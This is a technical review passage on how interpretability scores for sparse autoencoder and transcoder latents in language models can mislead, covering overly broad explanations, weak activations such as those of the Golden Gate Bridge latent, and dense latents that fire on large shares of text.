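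For example, a detection test might use five passages that activate the unit and five random passages that don't contain "stop". A judge given the explanation "the word 'stop'" would label only the first five as activating and score 100%. If the test also included five passages that contain "stop" but don't activate the unit, with phrases such as "bus stop" and "stop the car", the judge would label those as activating too, and its accuracy would fall to 10 out of 15, or 67%. With the explanation "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'", it would be right on all 15, so the original ten passages could not distinguish the two explanations.

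Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their latents become sparser and more specific. The reason follows from the definitions of the two rates:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{specificity} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(C)}$$

If the concept in the explanation occurs 50 times as often as the latent is active, sensitivity cannot exceed 0.02. So if a larger dictionary splits a latent into narrower ones and the explanations stay as general as before, sensitivity falls, but the score on a test with random passages will hardly change.

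Puri and colleagues found a similar case in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B. The latent responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". It scored well on two measures of whether natural text that strongly activates the latent contains the concept. It scored badly on a measure they call clarity, in which a language model writes new passages from the description and the researchers check whether these activate the latent more than ordinary text does. A passage about a leather belt fits the description but does not activate the latent.

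A thorough test for overly broad explanations would find many passages that fit the explanation and check whether the latent activates on each. Gao and colleagues considered this too expensive with GPT-4 as the judge, so they used explanations that a computer can apply without a language model. Their method starts from a text that activates the latent and finds the shortest ending of that text that still activates it at least half as strongly. It then replaces tokens one at a time to see which can vary. This produces word patterns with gaps, which are easy to run over any amount of text. For one latent, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they were almost always right but missed nearly half of the activations. For another, precision was 0.06 and recall was 0.05. Patterns like these can only describe simple latents, so low scores may be due more to the limits of the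 method than to the latent.

### A perfect score with a wrong explanation

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) gives an example of a latent with perfect automated interpretability scores. Its explanation is that it responds to the verb "search" and its variants, often in contexts of looking for something or investigating. But one of its activating passages lists the books *Man's Search for Meaning* and *God in Search of Man*, and the latent is inactive on one of the two instances of "Search" there. The word "verb" also seems to be wrong, because other activating passages include "the search for opportunity" and "the search had to", where "search" is a noun.

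The latent comes from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a layer's output from that layer's input. This transcoder's activations are all either 0 or 1, so weak activations, a common problem with ordinary SAE latents, cannot explain the mismatch.

The test was unlikely to reveal the mistake. In detection, the list of books counts as an activating passage because the latent is active somewhere in it, and the word "Search" will lead a judge to classify it that way. Fuzzing would reveal the inactive instance only if one of the wrong marks landed on it. The test used 50 activating and 50 random non-activating passages per latent. Even if the judge gets all 50 activating passages right, its true error rate on such passages could be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence.

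Quirke and colleagues report F1 instead of accuracy because latents are inactive far more often than active. This would work well on natural text, but their test set has equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. The latent from the earlier calculation, which is active in a tenth of the passages that contain its concept, has an F1 of 0.18 on natural text and more than 0.99 on a balanced set like theirs.

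How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone browsing a dictionary for latents to study loses little if a latent labeled "the verb 'search'" responds to most but not all forms of the word. But a monitor that has to catch every instance of something needs sensitivity, and a perfect score is poor evidence of sensitivity.

### Testing GPT-4's most confident explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested what OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons imply about text and about the model. The researchers drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 explanations with a simulation score of at least 0.8.

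For the observational test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. If the explanation is right, the neuron should be active on all of them. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron is active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered it. Precision was 0.64, as noted above, and recall was 0.50, so the explanations covered only half of the neurons' activations. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. In the test sentences, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and it was active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

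The explanations were therefore informative but unreliable, despite scores of 0.8 or more. Within this group, simulation score and F1 were almost uncorrelated (−0.1), though the range of scores was narrow. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero.

The paper gives an example of an explanation that can score high despite low precision. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test uses five top-activating texts and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random texts mentions it is about 0.5%. Otherwise, the mistake doesn't affect the score. In the observational test, about half of the sentences would contain "2001".

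The intervention test checks whether the model uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. In the paper's example, the prompt is "The year after 2023 is", which a model should complete with 2024. The test runs the model on this prompt but replaces the values of some neurons with their values from "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons encode the year, the answer should change to 2001. In the actual experiments, the model converted units, compared numbers, chose the tense of a verb or named a capital city.

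For each task, the researchers chose neurons in three ways: at random, by the scores of GPT-4's explanations for the relevant concept, and by how closely the neurons' activity tracked the concept in the test inputs. Choosing by GPT-4's explanations worked about as well as choosing at random, except for numbers. Choosing by activity worked far better, so the layers did contain neurons that matter for these tasks, but the explanations were a poor guide to them. Even choosing by activity required hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted. This suggests that individual neurons are the wrong unit for such claims, however good the explanation.

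### How far this carries over to SAE latents

SAE latents do better than neurons on some tests but not on others. Puri and colleagues compared 1,000 neurons with 1,000 SAE latents from the same layer number in Gemma 2 2B. The latents scored higher on purity, a measure of specificity (0.69 compared with 0.61). They were also better at steering the model's output towards the described concept, though their average was still low (0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for neurons). They scored lower on clarity (0.57 compared with 0.67). Many latents had descriptions that were close to the right concept but too imprecise for a language model to write text that would activate them.

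Low clarity could come from the description or from the latent itself. Tian and colleagues leave out the description to find out which. They show GPT-4.1-mini fifteen texts that activate a latent and ask it for ten new ones like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents, also for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled latents, 2,061 were active often enough and on short enough extracts to be tested. Most had high sensitivity. Among the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on the SAEBench detection test, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. Chance could explain some of the 82, because with ten texts per latent, a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would have a measured sensitivity of 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. But its measured sensitivity would almost never be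 0.2 or less, so chance cannot explain the 23.

To check whether the generated texts were just poor imitations, people compared texts with a latent's real activating examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of actual activating texts. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated. So some SAE latents with excellent scores fail to activate on much of the text they appear to represent.

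This result is much better than the one for the GPT-2 neurons, but the tests differ. Tian and colleagues judge text by its similarity to the examples and don't rely on an explanation, which could be too broad. They also filtered out nearly 80% of the latents, including rare ones and those that need a long context, and acknowledge that this may favour simple latents. The sensitivity of the removed latents is unknown. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider SAEs, so the 6% figure may not hold for SAEs of other sizes.

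### What a low score can mean

A high score shows that at least one explanation lets a judge predict the latent's activations on the test text. The score depends on the explanation and the judge as well as the latent, so a low score shows only that this explainer and judge failed, and another pair might succeed.

The choice of explainer, the model that writes the descriptions, can greatly affect scores. Puri and colleagues had six language models describe SAE latents from the same dictionary and evaluated all the descriptions in the same way. Average purity was 0.73 with GPT-4o as the explainer and 0.35 with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Specificity depends on the description as well as the latent, so it can change even if the latent stays the same. The gap was much smaller among capable explainers, with Llama 3.3 70B reaching 0.70. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that explanations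 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those by Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were about as good as a human's.

Two explainers that are equally good on average may still disagree about individual latents. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* scored the same latents with explanations from Gemini Flash and from GPT-4o mini, using the same judge for both. In the two models studied, stable differences between latents accounted for 0.75 and 0.85 of the variation in detection scores, 0.57 and 0.44 in simulation scores, and only 0.30 and 0.13 in fuzzing scores. A latent's fuzzing score may therefore depend more on which model wrote the explanation than on the latent itself.

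A latent's score also depends on the judge. The odd-one-out task from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* isolates the judge's influence, because the judge sees passages but no explanation. People were right 65% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 27%, compared with 20% for guessing. Anyone who relied on that model would conclude that most of these latents are close to uninterpretable. Larger models agreed well with people about which latents were easier, but still tended to underrate the latents' interpretability. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B, while the two models' detection and fuzzing scores had similar distributions.

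Other low scores come from how the test is set up. Tian and colleagues looked at latents with high sensitivity but low SAEBench scores and found that most seemed interpretable, so they attributed the low scores mainly to noise. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token passages to miss latents that depend on a longer context. A latent may also have a meaning that people can recognize from examples but cannot easily put into words.

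Finally, some latents are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It is active where such words are likely to come next, but these contexts have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. To predict when it is active, a judge would have to predict Gemma's next words, which means reproducing much of the model's computation. "Promotes words about reputation" is a short and useful explanation of this latent, but a test based on activating text gives it a low score.

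## Whether explanations hold at weak activations

An explanation can fit the text that activates a latent most strongly but not most of the other text that activates it. Researchers tend to name latents after their strongest examples, which are a small and often unusual share of the text that activates them. If the name fits only those examples, the latent may still be polysemantic, with other meanings at activation levels nobody examined.

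### Why the strongest examples mislead

A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 will be active about 1,000 times in a sample of 10 million tokens, so its top 20 examples are only 2% of the total. Looking at everything above half of the maximum may not add much, because latents tend to have many weak activations and few strong ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a latent's nonzero activations follow an exponential distribution. Among n of them, the largest will be roughly ln n times the mean, and the share that exceeds half of the largest will be about

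$$e^{-(\ln n)/2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For a latent with 10,000 nonzero activations, this is 1%. Real latents may not follow this distribution, but for any latent whose distribution has a similar shape, the upper half of the activation spectrum contains very little of the activity.

Sampling "across the spectrum" can also underrepresent weak activations. If researchers divide the range from zero to the maximum into ten intervals of equal width and sample equally from each, the lowest interval in this example contains 60% of the activations but supplies only a tenth of the sample. A latent can therefore look consistent over most of its range and still be inconsistent on most of the text that activates it. Sampling equally from deciles would represent weak activations in proportion to their frequency, because each decile contains a tenth of the activations.

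Researchers had run into the problem with neurons before SAEs became popular. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences from each of several datasets that most strongly activated a neuron in the final layer of BERT, Google's language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. Those from novels were about people taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each dataset suggests a clear explanation that fails on the other two.

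Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets for neurons, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets. They also found patterns in 82% of the top-ten sets for random directions, so a clear pattern among a neuron's strongest examples was no evidence that the neuron was special.

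Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. As a result, the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another, whether or not the direction is meaningful. The datasets also occupy different regions of the space. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten activations from two datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, one dataset's top ten were all weaker than the other's, so the pattern in the weaker dataset came from a lower part of the neuron's range.

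These neurons are coordinates of a dense vector that summarizes a whole sentence. SAEs are supposed to find cleaner units, but we need separate evidence to know whether they do so at weak activations as well as strong ones.

### Arabic script and DNA

Bricken and colleagues knew that polysemantic neurons can look monosemantic in their top examples, so their human rater scored each latent at 11 evenly spaced levels of activation. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and the rater considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. But the lower activation levels were less consistent with the explanations than the higher ones.

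For a few latents, a program could replace the rater. One latent responds to Arabic script, which is easy to recognize because its characters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

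"Arabic script" is a poor description of the weakest activations, since three in four of them are on something else. But 25% of them are on Arabic, almost 200 times its share of the training text, so weak activations are still evidence of Arabic, though much less reliable evidence than strong ones.

To check whether the latent was a fluke, the researchers trained a second copy of the language model from a different random start, with its own SAE. This SAE had a latent that also responds to Arabic script, and its activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. The second latent is more specific to Arabic script at activations between 0 and 1, which suggests that some of the first latent's weak responses to other text are due to chance in training.

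Much of the apparent impurity of a latent for DNA sequences came from the test, a program that accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. Above an activation of 6, all ten of the random examples shown were DNA, but at lower activations the latent was often active where the program found none. When the researchers read the examples on which the two disagreed, the latent was right in all but two. The program had missed sequences containing spaces, such as "TGG AGT". In another case, the latent was active on the punctuation just before a DNA sequence, and switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting the letters that came next.

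The researchers chose these latents because a program can check them, and they acknowledge that the choice is cherry-picked. It would be much harder to write a program that recognizes text about fantasy games, for example. For most latents, there is no independent way to tell whether a mismatch at weak activations comes from the latent or from the test.

Cunningham and colleagues found significantly lower scores on random text alone, where most activations are weak, than on the usual mixture of top and random text. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because their samples were too small to contain strong activations of any but the most common latents. They therefore expect the test to underestimate the true correlation. This bias is probably worse for SAE latents than for the alternatives, because SAE latents are active less often. The lower scores could mean that the explanations fail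 at weak activations, but small samples could also lower the scores of good explanations.

One of their latents shows a mild form of the weak-activation problem. It activates mostly on apostrophes, especially when it activates strongly, but some of its weaker activations are on other punctuation. The explanation "apostrophes" is therefore a little too narrow, but that isn't a reason to call the latent polysemantic.

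### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

No simple program can recognize a reference to the Golden Gate Bridge in every form that it might take. Templeton and colleagues therefore had Claude 3 Opus read text that activated a latent and rate how well the proposed explanation fitted it:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The concept is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | The concept is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the marked text |
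| 2 | The concept is loosely related to the marked text, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | The concept cleanly identifies the marked text |

They did this for about 1,000 activations of each of four latents, which they had picked for their straightforward meanings. Text that strongly activated a latent was always highly consistent with the explanation, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. A latent for transit infrastructure activates strongly on trains, ferries and tunnels, and its weak activations include mechanical instructions about which holes to use for particular parts.

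The published charts show the mix of ratings at each level of activation, so it is easy to see that the strong activations fit the explanation but hard to see how few they are. Robert Huben, a co-author of Cunningham and colleagues' paper, made this objection in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), posted shortly after the study came out. He accepts that, when very active, the latent corresponds to the bridge. But Claude's rating for the median text that activates the latent is "irrelevant". Judging by eye from the chart, Huben estimates that the bridge is a good description of less than 10% of the activations.

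Templeton and colleagues also showed that the latent affects the model's behaviour. When they fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. That is good evidence about the latent's direction, but as Huben points out, the experiment used a very strong activation, and the dispute is about weak ones. Setting the latent to a tenth of its maximum would be a more relevant test.

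The objection matters most for uses that depend on when a latent is active. In Huben's example, a safety system shuts a model down if its "code error" latent is active too often. If the latent is mostly active on text without code errors, the system will often raise false alarms. A higher threshold would avoid many of these but miss some real errors. By contrast, steering a model with the latent only requires its direction to have the right effect when strongly active.

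### How a high score can hide the weak activations

Suppose a latent is tested on 200 tokens. On ten of them, the text is about concept A and the latent's activation is 10. On another 90, the text has nothing to do with A and the activation is 2. On the remaining 100, the activation is zero. The explanation is "A", and a perfect judge predicts 10 on the ten tokens about A and zero on the other 190.

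The simulation score is the correlation between the predictions and the true activations. The true activations have a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 2.20, the predictions have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.18, and the mean of their product is 5, so

$$\rho = \frac{5 - 1.4 \times 0.5}{2.20 \times 2.18} \approx 0.90$$

By the standards of the original test, this is an excellent score. Other measures of the same predictions give a very different impression:

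| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation of activations with predictions | 0.90 |
| Correlation of their ranks (Spearman) | 0.43 |
| Share of activating tokens that are about A | 10% |
| Share of total activation that falls on A | 36% |
| Detection accuracy, with each token as one example | 55% |

The total activation is 10 × 10 + 90 × 2 = 280, of which 100 falls on A. For detection, the judge correctly classifies the ten tokens on A and the 100 where the latent is inactive, or 110 out of 200. The correlation is so much higher because it depends on squared values. An activation of 10 counts 25 times as much as an activation of 2, so the ten tokens on A account for 74% of the total squared activation. Adding more text where the latent is inactive, so that it fires as rarely as a real one, would hardly change the correlation, which would approach the square root of 0.74, or 0.86.

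The rank correlation that Bricken and colleagues used is much less forgiving, because it treats the step from 0 to 2 as a real difference. Detection goes further and ignores strength altogether. If the activating examples are a fair sample of the latent's activity, the explanation fits a share q of them, and the judge never raises a false alarm, the formula for balanced accuracy reduces to

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1 + q}{2}$$

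We can therefore work out how much of a feature's activity an explanation covers from a detection score on such a test, but not from a high simulation score on strong and random examples.

### Accuracy by decile

Paulo and colleagues test every activation decile equally, so their results show where explanations fail. Explanations written only from the strongest examples were the best at rejecting text that did not activate the latent, but they did badly on the lowest deciles. Explanations written from random examples, or from examples across the full activation range, lost less accuracy on weak activations.

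Better explanations can therefore fix part of the problem, but the rest remained even when the explainer was given weakly activating examples. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only strongly activating examples would not have shown the improvement, because narrow explanations would score well on it.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* allows a rough estimate of coverage. For each latent, the judge saw 50 activating passages, spread evenly over ten quantiles, and 50 non-activating ones. Its detection accuracy averaged 75.8% over about 500 latents from an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. By the formula above, it must have recognized at least 52% of the activating passages, and more if it wrongly flagged any non-activating ones. For an SAE trained on the smaller model Pythia-160M, an accuracy of 70.2% implies at least 40%.

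If Huben's estimate of under 10% for the Golden Gate Bridge latent is right, that latent did much worse than these averages. The comparison is loose, because the judge in a detection test may recognize a passage by its general topic, whereas Claude rated how well the explanation fit the marked text. The Gemma SAE also keeps only the 32 largest activations on each token, which discards many weak ones, while the Claude SAEs had no such limit and averaged up to 300 per token. The severity of the weak-activation problem may depend a good deal on the SAE's design.

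The same study compared SAEs with transcoders. Explanations became less accurate as activations weakened in both, but the decline was slower in transcoders. A transcoder variant with an extra direct connection from input to output scored 79.6% on Gemma 2 2B, so its explanations covered at least 59% of the activating passages. The researchers take this to mean that transcoder latents are probably more monosemantic over their full activation range.

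All of these results depend on explanations, which may be at fault. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* avoids them with its odd-one-out test. The four activating passages in each set of five come from the same decile, so the researchers could measure accuracy separately for weak and strong activations. They used SAEs from SmolLM2, a small model with 135 million parameters. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest decile than for the weakest. People were right 78% of the time on the highest deciles, compared with 65% overall. But accuracy for weak activations was still well above the 20% expected from guessing, and it stayed above 75% for the most interpretable latents.

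So weak activations are usually not random. But the test shows only that weak examples have something in common. A latent could still have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and another when it is weakly active. To check for this, the researchers ran a second version in which all five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different activation decile than the other four. If a latent had the same meaning at every strength and its exact activation carried no further information, the judge could only guess which passage was the odd one out.

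The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, did better than that for many pairs of deciles. With four passages from the top decile and one from the bottom, it was right 51% of the time. The researchers conclude that most of the latents cannot be both monosemantic and simply on or off. They also found no clear evidence of latents that track a single quantity from weak to strong, such as how angry a text is. If latents did this, one strong example among four weak ones should be as easy to spot as one weak example among four strong ones, but the judge was right only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the weak examples differ so much that any of them looks more out of place than the strong one.

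Quirke and colleagues describe a transcoder latent that behaves differently at weak activations. In the top seven activation deciles, it is active on several kinds of token inside Python documentation strings. In the lower three, it is active in a wider range of text unrelated to code. Its explanation, a list of uses for special characters and symbols, does not mention this change. A perfect judge given the explanation "Python documentation strings" would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.85, which many people would accept as a good score for a monosemantic latent.

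Recent studies increasingly include weak activations in the procedure from the start. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations, and its test examples also cover all four quartiles. It also adds harder negative examples, in which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. These are especially useful for testing weak activations. If weak activations fall on related concepts, the judge has to distinguish them from related text that does not activate the latent, and random text does not test this.

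### Whether the weak activations matter

The usual reply is that strong activations have more effect on the model. An activation of 10 contributes five times as much to the reconstructed vector as an activation of 2. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the effect on the output is also roughly proportional to the activation. For larger models, they give heuristic arguments that they say are not watertight. Templeton and colleagues make the same point about Claude and find it encouraging that the strong activations are so specific.

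This is a claim about individual activations, but weak activations are far more numerous. In the 200-token example, each token about A has five times as much activation as each unrelated one, but the unrelated tokens together have 64% of the total. In the comments on Huben's post, another co-author of the Cunningham paper suggested measuring this split by dividing the latent's total activation on text about the bridge by its total activation on all text.

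Bricken and colleagues weighted the Arabic latent's activations by strength and found that most of the total comes from Arabic text, so the explanation of that latent holds when strength is taken into account. It is less clear whether the same is true of the Golden Gate Bridge latent. If a tenth of its activations are about the bridge, they would have to be nine times as strong as the others, on average, to make up half of the total.

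Another line of defence is that weak activations may have an innocent explanation. One is that the SAE has found nearly the right direction. Suppose the model represents A along one direction and an unrelated feature B along another at right angles to it, and the latent's direction is tilted 12 degrees from A towards B. Ignoring the bias term, the latent's activation is

$$f = a \cos 12^\circ + b \sin 12^\circ \approx 0.98\,a + 0.21\,b$$

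where a and b are the strengths of the two features. Text with only A at a strength of 10 produces an activation of 9.8, and text with only B at the same strength produces 2.1. This is almost the same pattern as in the 200-token example, and it comes from a latent that points very close to a real feature. Bricken and colleagues suggest that such a tilt could explain the inconsistency they saw in the lower intervals.

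The overlap may also be in the model itself, as interference between features in superposition. Cunningham and colleagues argue that interference from many features should produce a roughly bell-shaped distribution of activations, while a real feature should produce a long tail of strong activations. They found that latents with more skewed activations did have higher interpretability scores, but the correlation was only about 0.2.

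Templeton and colleagues list further possibilities. The strength of an activation might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present. A latent might respond strongly to central examples of a concept and weakly to related ones, as the Golden Gate Bridge latent seems to do with other San Francisco landmarks. Or the explanation might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at weak activations, as happened with the test for DNA.

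These accounts have different implications for monosemanticity. If weak activations are responses to related ideas, the latent has one broad meaning and needs a broader explanation. If they come from a tilted direction, the latent is slightly polysemantic, though still a good indicator of the feature. The odd-one-out results are evidence that weak activations are not generally pure noise, because noise would not give weak examples anything in common. But no study here sorts a representative sample of latents by the cause of their weak activations, so a benign cause is a hypothesis that has to be checked for any given latent.

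A more practical response is to ignore activations below some threshold. Templeton and colleagues report that rounding weak activations to zero can make latents more specific without substantially increasing reconstruction error. Huben suggests interpreting a latent as if it switched on only at about half of its maximum. In the 200-token example, a threshold of 5 would make the explanation "A" perfect.

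The explanation would then describe a different unit from the one the SAE uses. With the exponential distribution from earlier, a threshold at half of the maximum discards 99% of a latent's activations, and some of these may be on the concept. For instance, more than a few of the Arabic latent's weak activations are on Arabic text. Anyone who adopts a threshold should therefore report it, along with the resulting reconstruction error and how many of the concept's occurrences the latent still detects. Huben also asks how many tokens would have any strongly active latent. If few would, the thresholded dictionary would leave most text unexplained.

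Weak activations also enter the reconstruction together, even if each is small. Suppose 200 latents are active on a token, ten of them at a strength of 10 and 190 at a strength of 2. If their directions are at right angles, the squared length of the reconstructed vector, apart from the constant, is

$$10 \times 10^2 + 190 \times 2^2 = 1760$$

The weak activations supply 760 of this total, or 43%, so an account of the token that mentions only the ten strong latents leaves out much of the SAE's output vector.

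The same is true of circuits, which are accounts of how latents in one layer combine to produce latents in the next. The commenter on Huben's post imagines a later latent that adds the Golden Gate Bridge latent to a latent for positive sentiment. We could understand this later latent when the bridge latent is strongly active, but not when both inputs are weak, because nobody has worked out what a weakly active bridge latent means. The commenter also says that a concept such as deception could be represented by weak activations of several latents, all named after something else.

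There is a little evidence against that last possibility. When Templeton and colleagues set the "code error" latent to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output that correct code would have produced, even though the program contained a bug. This suggests that other latents did not preserve the information about the bug. But the intervention was a much bigger change than switching the latent off, and it may have overwhelmed whatever the other latents contributed.

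Quirke and colleagues designed their binary transcoders to eliminate weak activations, so that a latent could not have other meanings when it was only weakly active. On the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2, the average latent became easier to explain, but the reconstructions were less accurate, and substituting them for the real values did more damage to the model's predictions. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because a binary latent also cannot represent how strongly a feature is present.

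The binary transcoders also had more latents that were active on a very large share of text, and these were hard to interpret. One was active on more than half of all tokens, while no latent in the ordinary version was active on more than 10%. When the researchers weighted each latent's score by how often it was active, the binary version lost its advantage and often did slightly worse. They hypothesize that information from the weak activations had moved into these very active latents. This trade-off may not be universal. In a single run on a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the binary version stayed ahead even after weighting, with a fuzzing F1 of 0.80 compared with 0.66.

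## Latents that fire on a large share of all text

Some latents are active on a tenth, a third or even half of all tokens. Researchers call these dense latents, usually with a threshold of 10% of tokens, although some counts use 1% and some analyses use 20%. Dense latents fit poorly with a method built on sparsity, because superposition depends on features being sparse and few nameable concepts are present on every second word. Either they are artifacts of training, or the model represents some things that are not sparse.

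### How many there are

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, in which each latent has a learned threshold and any value below it becomes zero. The paper compared this design with TopK and Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. Latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens were consistently more common in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated SAEs. With a cutoff of 1%, Gated SAEs had about as many such latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 was high, so the ranking of the designs depends on the cutoff.

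Latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens always made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary, which is about 79 latents. But 79 such latents would supply about eight or more of the latents active on an average token, in SAEs where that total (the L0) is below 100.

The dense latents tended to look less interpretable than the rest, though this tendency was weaker in sparser SAEs. When five people rated randomly chosen latents, the three designs scored about equally on interpretability. These findings are compatible because the raters saw only 405 latents. If 0.06% of latents are dense, a random sample of 405 will contain 0.24 dense latents on average.

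Gao and colleagues looked at the densest latents in several SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found the same ones each time. One latent, active on about 40% of tokens, is more active later in the text, and another, active on about 35%, is more active earlier. A third, active on about 30%, has a large, nearly constant activation on the first token and weak activations elsewhere. The texts were 64 tokens long, so first tokens are 1.6% of the total, and the description "the first token" covers at most about 5% of this latent's activations. A fourth latent, active on about 20% of tokens, responds most strongly to repetitive text such as lists of dates, but random examples of its activity look unrelated.

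Whole dictionaries can also become dense. GPT-2 Small's activation vectors have 768 entries, and with 512 latents active per token, many latents fired very often. Gao and colleagues compare such solutions to PCA, which also reuses the same directions for most vectors.

Concern about dense latents has influenced which SAEs people train. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* used the older ReLU design with a penalty on total activation as a conservative choice, because TopK and JumpReLU SAEs appeared to have some latents that fire very often.

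### How an average score hides them

In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80, 40 latents that each fire on half of all tokens would supply, on average, 20 of the 80 latents active on a token. But a random sample of 100 latents would contain only 0.24 of these 40 on average, and 78% of such samples would contain none.

Suppose that the dense latents have a detection score of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and all the others score 0.8. The average over latents is 0.799, almost the same as if the dense latents did not exist. An alternative is to weight each latent's score sᵢ by the share of tokens on which it fires, pᵢ:

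$$\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{60 \times 0.8 + 20 \times 0.5}{80} = 0.725$$

The denominator is L0. The plain average describes a latent picked at random from the dictionary, and the weighted average describes one picked from those active on a random token. The weighted average is more relevant to anyone using an SAE to interpret a particular text. Weighting the scores of a small random sample will not give a reliable estimate, because most samples miss the dense latents. It is better to sample latents in proportion to how often they fire, or to score all the dense ones separately.

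In a 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommended reporting both averages. They describe an extreme hypothetical SAE in which nearly every latent represents one pair of adjacent tokens, while a small group of dense latents reconstructs the entire activation vector. The plain average would be excellent, although the interpretable latents would contribute nothing to the reconstruction. In the real SAEs they tested, scores fell as firing rates rose, at every level of sparsity.

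Weighting helps only if the underlying score works for dense latents, and some scores are inflated for them. For a latent that fires on half of tokens, the explanation "any token" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. For a latent that fires on one token in 10,000, the same explanation has an F1 of 0.0002. Gao and colleagues had this problem with their word patterns. In a dictionary of 2,048 latents with 512 active at a time, the average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens, and the patterns explained these latents easily. But the latents in such dense solutions looked noticeably less interpretable by eye.

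Detection on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages avoids this, but non-activating passages are hard to find for these latents. If a latent fires on a random 10% of tokens, only 3% of 32-token passages contain no activation. Real activations cluster, so the true share is higher, but those passages are still likely to be unusual text.

### The case that they are artefacts

SAE training does little to discourage dense latents. The sparsity penalty in a JumpReLU SAE is proportional to L0, the sum of the latents' firing rates, so it does not depend on how those rates are distributed. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 5,000 latents that each fire on one token in 10,000. If the dense latent reduces reconstruction error more than the 5,000 do together, training will favour it. Fixing k in a TopK SAE also limits only the total firing rate.

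Smith and colleagues changed the penalty so that frequent latents cost more:

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i \left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

The new penalty is nearly the same as the old one for latents that fire much less often than p₀. If p₀ is 0.1, the penalty for a latent that fires on half of all tokens is six times as large as before. The new penalty removed most of the dense latents, but reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU SAE at the same L0. The plain average scores showed no clear pattern, while the weighted averages tended to improve.

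That improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the latents are closer to the model's features. Smith and colleagues point out that the penalty may just split a dense latent into several less frequent ones that are equally hard to interpret. A comment on their post about the penalty, *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, adds that if the model uses a group of directions on most tokens, an accurate SAE should find dense latents there. Splitting them could raise the scores while making the SAE a worse description of the model.

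Binary transcoders have more dense latents, so they are another case where the design matters. Quirke and colleagues show examples from a latent that fires on more than half of all tokens, including in passages about loan applications, cinnamon for weight loss, a cyclone and the United States Capitol, with no apparent common topic. They hypothesize that such latents carry information that weak activations would otherwise carry. If so, dense latents can be a by-product of the SAE's design and still contain information from the model.

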